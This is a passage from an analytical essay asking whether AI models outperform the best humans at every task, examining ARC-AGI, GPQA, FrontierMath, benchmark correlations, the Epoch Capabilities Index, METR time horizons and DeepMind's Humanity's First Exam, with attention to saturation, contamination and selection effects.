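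The claim that people solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that anyone solved them all. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that 62% of 13,405 human attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 5's 90.4% is therefore well above a typical tester's success rate, but below the 100% that the whole group scores if it gets credit for every puzzle a member solved. Comparing the model with the group is closer to the question of whether AI beats the best human at every task, but a model can at most tie a score of 100%.

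*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-1 study that collected over 1,700 attempts from 316 people, only about four attempts for each of 400 public puzzles.

### Science, mathematics and computer use

GPQA tests graduate-level science with questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. When it appeared in late 2023, the best model scored 39%, while experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves. According to Margondai and colleagues, models overtook the experts about a year later. R&D World reports a best score of 93% by 2025 and gives a third expert baseline of 81.2%. A model scoring 77% would have passed the first two baselines but not the third. All three are averages, so they don't show how well the best specialist on each question would have done.

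Answering such questions is also only part of doing science. R&D World contrasts the GPQA result with PaperArena, a test of working with research papers, where the best AI system scored 38.8% and PhD-level experts scored 83.5%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI released the set in July 2025. ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 "未知に挑む力"人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected 43-problem version in September 2026, which means it solved all but one. The set has no human baseline comparable to GPQA's. The mathematicians who wrote the problems can solve their own, but few people could solve problems from so many fields. The best human on a given problem may well be its author, in which case a correct answer matches the best human but does not exceed them.

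Progress on computer use has been less complete. OSWorld tests models on ordinary computer tasks, such as changing settings or editing a spreadsheet. At its launch in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Later models came close to the human score, but when OSWorld 2.0 launched, the best model completed only 20.6% of its tasks in full. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra "the world's best computer use model", which ranks it against other models rather than people.

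Reading analog clocks has lagged behind all of these. On ClockBench, the best model in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index read 50.1% of clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World. By then, models had won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad. The ClockBench result predates GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may read clocks better. But Astra's poor counting on HumanSightBench, described earlier, suggests that basic visual skills are still uneven.

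### Two readings of the same record

Someone who expects AI to surpass people at every task can argue that the next weakness testers find is unlikely to be permanent, because the gaps they find keep closing. Critics could once cite abstract puzzles, research mathematics and unfamiliar games as weaknesses, but by late 2026 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on a benchmark for each.

A sceptic can point out that testers have always found another gap in AI ability. o3 solved half of ARC-AGI-1 but almost none of ARC-AGI-2, which looks much the same. Similarly, a near-human score on OSWorld was followed by 20.6% on its successor. If a high score is such a poor guide to performance on a slightly different test, it is an even poorer guide to performance on tasks that nobody has tested.

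Both readings fit the scores, because people design new benchmarks to be hard for current models. A low initial score shows that a gap exists, but it doesn't show how many others there are. How hard testers have to search for gaps would be more informative. If they need longer and stranger tasks each time, they are probably running out of weaknesses to find.

The ARC series offers some evidence that it may be getting harder to find puzzles of its kind that are easy for people but hard for AI. People needed about 30 seconds for a puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second, and the median successful attempt at a game in the third took 8.1 minutes. For its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, and most people would find neither easy. AI still fails at simple tasks elsewhere, though. Astra did badly on HumanSightBench, even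 though its pictures are simple.

Chollet turned this search into a criterion in December 2024, writing about o3. He proposed that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tests that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize likewise says that as long as the gap between people and AI remains, "we do not have AGI". *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, called its human results the "receipt" for that conclusion. When Astra then passed the human baseline, the foundation still did not call it AGI. This is consistent with the criterion, which is not met while any other gap remains.

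The criterion, that no test is easy for people and hard for AI, is weaker than the claim that AI will beat the best humans at every task. An AI that beat them at everything would also meet the criterion, so each simple task that a model fails is a counterexample to both. But a model could meet the criterion by doing everything an ordinary person finds easy and still be a worse surgeon or novelist than the best human.

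### Whether benchmarks fall faster

Within the ARC series, the time from launch to a score above 90% has shrunk dramatically:

| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Later score | Time between launch and later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) | Under 7 years |
| GPQA | Late 2023 | 39% | 93% (2025) | About 2 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 16 months |
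| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months |

The table includes only benchmarks that models have nearly solved, which makes progress look faster than it is. ClockBench and OSWorld 2.0 don't qualify, and ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't qualify yet with the Standard harness, where Astra scores 62.7%.

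The launch dates also create much of the pattern. Models passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 within a few months of each other, and most models could not beat the first version until recently either, though it is more than six years older than the third. If Chollet had released the games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2019, models would probably have taken about seven years to beat them. A test released in 2026 is given to much stronger models from the start, so they can beat it sooner even if AI is improving no faster than before.

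New sets of puzzles that people find easy used to stay hard for AI for years, but the latest one lasted months. If that time fell to zero for every kind of test, Chollet's criterion would be met. The slower progress on simple visual tasks is a reason to doubt that the time is falling for all of them.

### What benchmark scores leave out

A score can't go above 100%, so a saturated benchmark gives little information about how far AI has passed people. ARC-AGI-3 originally gave no credit for playing a level more efficiently than the baseline. A revision in April 2026 allowed some, but the score for a whole game is still capped at 100%. A model that matches the baseline on every level therefore gets the same score as one that needs a tenth of the moves. *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this cap and compares the claim that people solve everything to "p-hacking",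 or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint about selection is fair, since AI would also score 100% if the foundation dropped every game that AI failed. But the foundation's separate counts of moves show Astra passing the baseline, so the cap hides less than momom2 feared.

Wrong answer keys are another problem. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have errors in their official answers. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath.

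Because of those corrections, Tier 4's first and latest scores come from different sets of problems, but the change can't account for much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong and models got no credit on those problems, an overall score of 5% would be just under 9% on the remaining ones, far below 97.6%.

Leaked questions can inflate scores much more. Margondai and colleagues describe evidence from SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Given only a bug's description, models correctly named the file containing it far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they had memorised some of the benchmark.

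Keeping the questions private doesn't fully solve this, because developers can train on similar ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes this has happened with the first two ARC versions, whether deliberately or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours ARC uses for its numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A model could also generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones.

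Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that the company's tiny model, with 75 million parameters and trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the first version's public test puzzles but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Specialised training can therefore produce a high score in a model that is clearly not a general intelligence. A high score is better evidence of general ability when the same model also does well on tests its developers did not prepare it for.

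Benchmarks also cover an unusual selection of tasks. Like contests, they favour work that someone can score cheaply and consistently. R&D World reports that of the more than 500 studies of AI in medicine covered by one review, nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. Developers also want a test on which the next few models will get different scores, so they have little use for tasks on which they expect every model to score zero for years.

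The ARC puzzles have the opposite bias, because their designers look for what AI does badly. To estimate the share of human tasks on which AI is catching up, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from everything people do and track AI's scores over several generations, but benchmark designers don't choose tasks that way.

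## Whether all abilities rise together

Benchmarks cover an odd selection of human tasks. That would matter much less if one underlying ability determined how well a model does at everything, because gains on tested tasks would carry over to untested ones. If models instead have many separate abilities, some can lag for as long as developers do nothing to improve them.

### Correlations between benchmarks

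Epoch AI has measured how closely benchmarks agree about which models are better. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. The median across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different ones. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.)

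The two medians are close. With five models, a correlation of 0.8 could mean that two pairs of adjacent models swap ranks between the benchmarks, and 0.7 could mean that the best model on one benchmark ranks third on the other. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in coding.

High correlations between benchmarks are easy to get, though, when the models come from different years. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age, but growing taller doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. Release date is to models what age is to these pupils. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, and some of its pairs of benchmarks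 have only five models in common.

### Principal component analysis

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how many abilities lie behind a table of scores. Each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its mathematics score on the horizontal axis and its coding score on the vertical one. If models that are good at one are good at the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud rising from left to right. The first component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction summarises both scores in a single number, and the first component's share of the variance is how much of the spread between models this number captures. The second component is the direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. The same calculation works with any number of benchmarks.

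The first component's share of the variance depends mainly on the average correlation between benchmarks. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, and each benchmark counts equally, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With four benchmarks, it is 25% if the scores are uncorrelated and 92.5% if every correlation is 0.9.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component, which Epoch calls "general capability", captured about half the variance. Its sizable weights were all positive, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model that ranks high on this component tends to do well on all of those benchmarks.

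The second component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they did well at working with software over many steps but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

Epoch describes two possible worlds that would produce such a table. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so anything that improves a model improves it everywhere. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve all of them at once because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores rise together in both worlds. On tasks that no customer pays for and no developer trains on, however, models would keep improving in the deep world but might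 not in the contingent one.

The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though they might spend that much even if skills transferred well. A direct test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark for an unusual task correlate with general capability. But nobody outside the companies knows which tasks are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on.

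### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses the pattern of shared improvement to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Results from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If several models score about 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, the new one must be harder. A later model tested only on the new benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as an early model tested only on the old one.

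*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, compares it to item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. Exam designers use answers to individual questions, while Epoch uses whole-benchmark scores, which are available for far more models, so the index is useful for measuring progress over many years. But like an average, the index can rise even when a model doesn't improve on its worst task.

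### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers have begun to specialise, the first component should matter less among recent models than among older ones. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this decline in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Only 22 had scores on all four benchmarks in the main comparison, which cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and coding (HumanEval).

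| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Krakauer suggests that a second factor emerged then, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot, but he says four models are too few to confirm it.

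Four models are also too few to confirm that the first component's share fell. If their scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component's share would still average about 60%, because four points always fit into three dimensions and chance correlations among so few are large. It is therefore hard to tell whether a share of 64% reflects no general factor or a strong one that looked weak by chance.

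A five-benchmark comparison that adds graduate-level science is somewhat better. The share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. The decline preceded reasoning models, and Krakauer attributes it to companies adopting different designs and training methods. Saturation may also explain part of the decline. When most models score above 90% on a test such as school arithmetic, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the test's correlation with the others even if no model has specialised.

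Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that beneath the general factor, models gain some skills at the expense of others. If so, new models might lose leads that older ones had won. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. Without a model's overall level, its five remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own level on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average remaining correlation must be about −1/4 for any set of models. Two pairs stayed clearly positive, competition mathematics with science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53). This is more informative, because it suggests that these pairs share something beyond general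 capability.

Newer and larger data still show a general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes scores taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Among 96 entries with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Some entries are the same model at different effort settings, so there are fewer than 96 independent models. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or long tasks with software tools did not form a separate factor.

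A second test in the same study had a different result. Zhu predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, first with one general factor and then with three. With the simpler prediction methods, which worked best, three factors predicted scores on the four work-related benchmarks better than one did. They reduced squared error by 3.7% of a benchmark's variance, so the extra factors added a little information. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better.

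Both studies also checked how much of the general factor is explained by release date. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. This reduced the first component's share on five benchmarks from 90% to 77%. The equivalent adjustment in Zhu's data lowered the general factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just under the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. So release date explains some of the pattern, but models from the same period that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others.

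Model size is one likely reason that abilities rise together. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models whose size is public and found that the dominant factor in their scores largely reflected the number of parameters. Making a model bigger improves it on most tests at once. This supports the view that general progress reaches many tasks, but only for the tasks in the data.

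### Fitted ceilings

Krakauer also fitted growth curves to the best score over time on the same five benchmarks. He chose between a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On MMLU, the best curve levelled off at 94%, about the highest score a perfect model could get given the errors in the answer key. The best curve levelled off at 92% on graduate-level science and at an impossible 104% on coding. On both mathematics tests, the best fit was a straight line that would pass 100% if it continued.

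Such ceilings would be useful if they were reliable, because AI could keep narrowing the gap forever without closing it if its ceiling were below the best human's level. But each curve had only seven to ten points, and the alternatives often fitted almost as well. The best score on graduate-level science has since reached 94.6%, above its estimated ceiling.

### Why correlation does not show parity

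The correlation between two tasks measures whether models' scores on them rise and fall together, not how those scores compare with people's. Suppose three generations of AI score 40%, 60% and 80% on mathematics and 4%, 6% and 8% on counting objects in pictures, while people score 50% and 96%. The two tasks are perfectly correlated, and one component explains all the variance. Yet the newest model is 30 points ahead of people in mathematics and 88 points behind in counting. At 2 points per generation, AI would need another 44 generations to match people at counting.

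Component analysis also cannot detect abilities that every model lacks. It relies on differences between models, so a test on which they all score close to zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, contributes almost nothing. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI and psychology researchers, makes this criticism of component studies in general. The team points out that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most relevant human abilities, and that the human population stays much the same, whereas AI models and their tests change every few months.

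They add that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. I don't think these beliefs conflict. If all models had exactly the same uneven profile and differed only in how advanced they were, a single component would explain all the differences between them, and each model could still be far above people on some tasks and far below on others.

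The team instead defines the abilities beforehand. They rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a science, and then find the level on each scale at which a model starts to fail. They use these profiles to predict whether a model will correctly answer questions from an unfamiliar benchmark. For 15 models, all old by now, the predicted chance of success was higher for a question the model got right than for one it got wrong in about 73% to 85% of such pairs. Guessing would give 50%. This approach can reveal an ability that every model lacks, but only if that ability is on the list.

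In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models and confirmed a general factor across ten benchmarks, meaning that models that scored well on one tended to score well on the others. They also found gaps when they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures.

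Adding a text description to the picture raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. On a test of abstract patterns, people found the same kind of problem much easier in pictures than in symbols, while models did better with symbols. These are not the newest models, and eleven people is a small sample. But the results show that a factor can rank models well and still fail to describe how they differ from people.

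### Models and people on four scales

A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index added nine groups of people, including average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers and committees, as test-takers alongside the AI models. It replaced the index's single scale with four because one scale cannot describe both people and models. Most people score almost perfectly on visual puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern.

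Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much it depends on each ability. The expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × S(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where *g* is the score from pure guessing and S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty. On an exam with four options per question, *g* is 0.25, so a test-taker at that point would score 62.5%.

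The model adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. That suits many exams better than jobs in which one weak part can stall the whole job. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge. The additive version predicted held-out scores far better than a single-scale version did, which is good evidence that one dimension isn't enough once people are included.

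The main problem is missing data. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker, and without added assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first is that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second is that each release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before, more so after a longer gap, unless the data indicate otherwise. The second assumption is awkward here because one thing we want to learn from the data is whether new releases improve at everything.

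| Ability | Main benchmarks | Best models, late August 2026 | Extrapolated dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below domain experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology, chemistry and graduate-level science questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group, with a probability of 85% to 95% | Already passed |
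| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | Mostly saturated tests | Below people, but only because no leading model has taken these tests | None |

These dates come from extending each ability's recent rate of progress over a year and a half. The estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

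In four of the ten runs, models will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks but are still below average people on fluid intelligence. The other six runs gave a different result that fits the scores equally well, so the data can't determine which is right. Even in those six, the 95% ranges for some crossings extend several years past the dates in the table, up to 2035.

The human data are even more limited. The average person's score on the visual physics test comes from three volunteers. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, one computer science student represents skilled generalists, and one three-time Olympiad gold medallist represents domain experts. The top performers' scores come from only two benchmarks, a mixed set of reasoning problems and a test of recognising places from photographs. Nobody measured top performers on the benchmarks that define fluid intelligence,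 so the forecast that AI will pass them on that ability in 2028 rests largely on assumptions about how the groups' scores relate.

Outscoring every human group on scientific knowledge is also a smaller achievement than it seems. The questions reward recall across a whole field, and even biologists and chemists with doctorates answer many of them wrong. A model above the top group on the scale can still score below the best human on a single benchmark.

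### An index of jaggedness

Researchers have also tried to express how uneven a model is as one number. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, first convert each of a model's scores into a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then cut off, or clip, any value beyond a limit *C*, for which they suggest 3, so that 5 becomes 3 and −4 becomes −3. Their jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped values across tasks:

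*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the clipped values. A model that is equally far above people at everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that is equally far below them.

Their example uses two tasks, a mathematics competition (AIME) and the first version of the ARC puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
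| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two values. It fell because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles, its weaker task. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, and it can't show that models are becoming smoother in general. With a third task on which both models are 2 standard deviations below people, *J* rises from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, so a single task without improvement is enough to reverse the trend.

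Clipping keeps a calculator, which would otherwise score thousands of standard deviations above people at multiplication, from dominating the index. But it also removes the part of the scale needed to compare models with the best humans. On a normal curve, about one person in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above average, which is nearly 11 million of the world's 8 billion people. The best of them would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. After clipping, they all get a 3, and so does any model that matches the weakest of them. A model could therefore score 3 on every task, with a *J* of 0 and the highest possible average, and still be worse than millions of people at each one.

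Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the top 1% or the top 0.1% of people. Either would make the limit easier to interpret, but neither comes close to the best human.

On some tests, the highest possible score is even closer to the human average. In this example, full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above the average in the mathematics competition and 1.6 above it on the puzzles. A perfect model would therefore have a *J* of 0.47 and look slightly jagged, only because people's scores vary more on one test than on the other.

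### Time horizons in different kinds of work

Another way to compare progress across fields is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's current measure uses 228 software tasks, and GPT-4's horizon on them is about 4 minutes. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which are shorter.

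The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. With METR's typical figures, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On two benchmarks where models operate websites and computer programs, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. Tesla's software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

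For Tesla, METR counted an hour of driving as a success if the human driver didn't have to take over. The data came from trips that owners recorded, and they may have used the software mainly where they expected it to work. METR converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on motorways. It thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figure may reflect Tesla's progress more than the limits of AI driving.

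The method works only if longer tasks are harder, which isn't always true. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability because finding a fact in a long video isn't the same as working for a long time. METR left video out of its main comparison for this reason. It also found that, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.

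### Fixed delays and growing distances

A lagging field's long-run delay depends much more on its doubling time than on its starting point. A horizon 50 times shorter than another needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach the longer one's present length. If both double every four months, that takes about 23 months, and the shorter horizon stays 23 months behind. The delay is 21 months if the horizon starts 40 times shorter, and 27 months if it starts 100 times shorter.

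If the shorter horizon also doubles more slowly, the gap between the two keeps growing. The table starts with a leading field at 100 minutes and two trailing fields at 2 minutes. One of the trailing fields doubles every 4 months and the other every 20 months.

| Months from now | Leading field, doubling every 4 months | Lagging field, doubling every 4 months | Lagging field, doubling every 20 months |
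|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 53 hours | 64 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 1,707 hours | 34 hours | 8 minutes |

The lagging field with the longer doubling time takes over nine years to reach 100 minutes, where the leading field started. It takes about 17 years to reach tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, while the other lagging field takes about three and a half. Both keep improving, so a growing gap doesn't refute the claim that AI will eventually do everything. But progress has to continue for much longer, and a forecast based on the leading fields would be wrong by more than a decade.

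Progress in computer use has roughly fit a fixed delay, since models later came close to the human score on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it warns that nearly all its evidence comes from benchmarks, mostly in fields that suit AI. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the data. METR had data on too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate.

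A horizon is also based on the working times of competent professionals, not the best humans. A model that completes half of the tasks that take these professionals an hour may do them worse than an expert would. For its software results, METR compares the working times to those of a new employee or contractor who doesn't yet know the project, because people familiar with it would be faster.

Newer comparisons across fields are scarce. In November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) still cited METR's 2025 figure of 40 to 100 times for computer use. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. These horizons doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of task. If those rates held for three years, the fastest-growing horizon would increase about 22-fold and the slowest about 7-fold, so the ratio of the fastest to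 the slowest would roughly triple. The estimates are noisy because some kinds of task had only a few benchmarks, and the real rates may differ by more or less than this.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI abilities are uneven relative to people's. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If a field's horizon is 1,000 times shorter than the leading field's, it would take about 40 months to reach the leading field's current horizon when doubling every four months, and more than 16 years when doubling every 20 months.

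## Tests of reliability on easy and adversarial tasks

A high average score can hide failures on questions that any competent person would get right. Some researchers look for such failures, either with questions that people find easy or with opponents trained against one particular program. An AI that beats the best humans at every task would have to pass these tests too.

### What Humanity's First Exam counts

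Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. Kelly and colleagues began with popular social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes, then wrote fresh questions. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

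According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family of four questions has an original and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model attempts each question four times and passes the family only if all 16 answers are correct.

DeepMind sampled each question six times, so the score is presumably the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct. If so, a model that gets a question wrong once in six attempts has a one-in-three chance of passing it.

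Kelly and colleagues also report a much more lenient score, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The top five models all reach 100% on it. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, a model could score 100% while misreading three of the four pictures every time.

### Mistakes that repeat

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single attempt and passed 92.4% of families. How many families one would expect it to pass depends on how its mistakes are distributed:

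| If Astra's mistakes | Families passed |
|---|---|
| were independent of each other (0.978¹⁶) | 70% |
| always fell on the same questions, scattered at random among families (0.978⁴) | 91.5% |
| always fell on the same families, on every question in them | 97.8% |
| Actual result | 92.4% |

So Astra's mistakes are far from independent. Its score is close to what it would be if it got the same few questions wrong every time. The rest of the top five show a similar pattern. If their mistakes were independent, models with single-try scores of 96% to 98% would pass 52% to 72% of families, but the five averaged 85.8%, and the lowest, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 80.5%.

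Further down the list, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%. Even a model that was right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would do no better than that lowest score. With only 136 families, differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

Real models therefore seem more like the accountant in the earlier example, who always got the same kinds of tax return wrong, than like a model that makes mistakes at random. This makes their mistakes harder to fix by repeating the question. If a model is wrong at random 3% of the time, asking it three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 0.3%, but this doesn't help if the model is always wrong on the same 3% of questions.

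Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that small error rates compound when a task has many steps, as they did over the twenty tax returns of each kind. This assumes that errors are independent. If the same errors repeat, the model may succeed every time on a task that avoids its weak spots, but it will nearly always fail on one that includes a weak spot.

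About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, so even if every other mistake was on a text-only question, the models' error rate would be about twice as high on picture questions as on text-only ones.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This fits the earlier evidence that visual judgement has been slow to improve. The models had to answer without writing code or using other tools, and a model that could enlarge part of a picture might do better.

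### Choosing questions that models fail

The exam isn't a fair sample of easy questions. DeepMind kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Failing the question also had to look absurd.

A model should therefore make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions than on the exam. The difference is hard to estimate because the filter is quite loose. Suppose each of the five models gets a question right 97% of the time. There is still a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) that their 20 combined answers include at least one mistake, in which case DeepMind would keep the question.

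The filter also makes newer models look better than older ones. DeepMind ran it in May and June 2026, so the questions were selected for the older models' mistakes and not for GPT-6.2 Astra's. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" by leading models over six months but doesn't quantify it. Some of that progress probably comes from how the questions were selected.

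Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026, with prizes worth $50,000 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If people struggle to find any, that will be better evidence of progress than a higher score on the old questions.

### People on the same questions

DeepMind selected the questions partly because people find them easy, and at least three out of four human raters correctly answered each original question in the final set. But Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with Astra's 97.8%.

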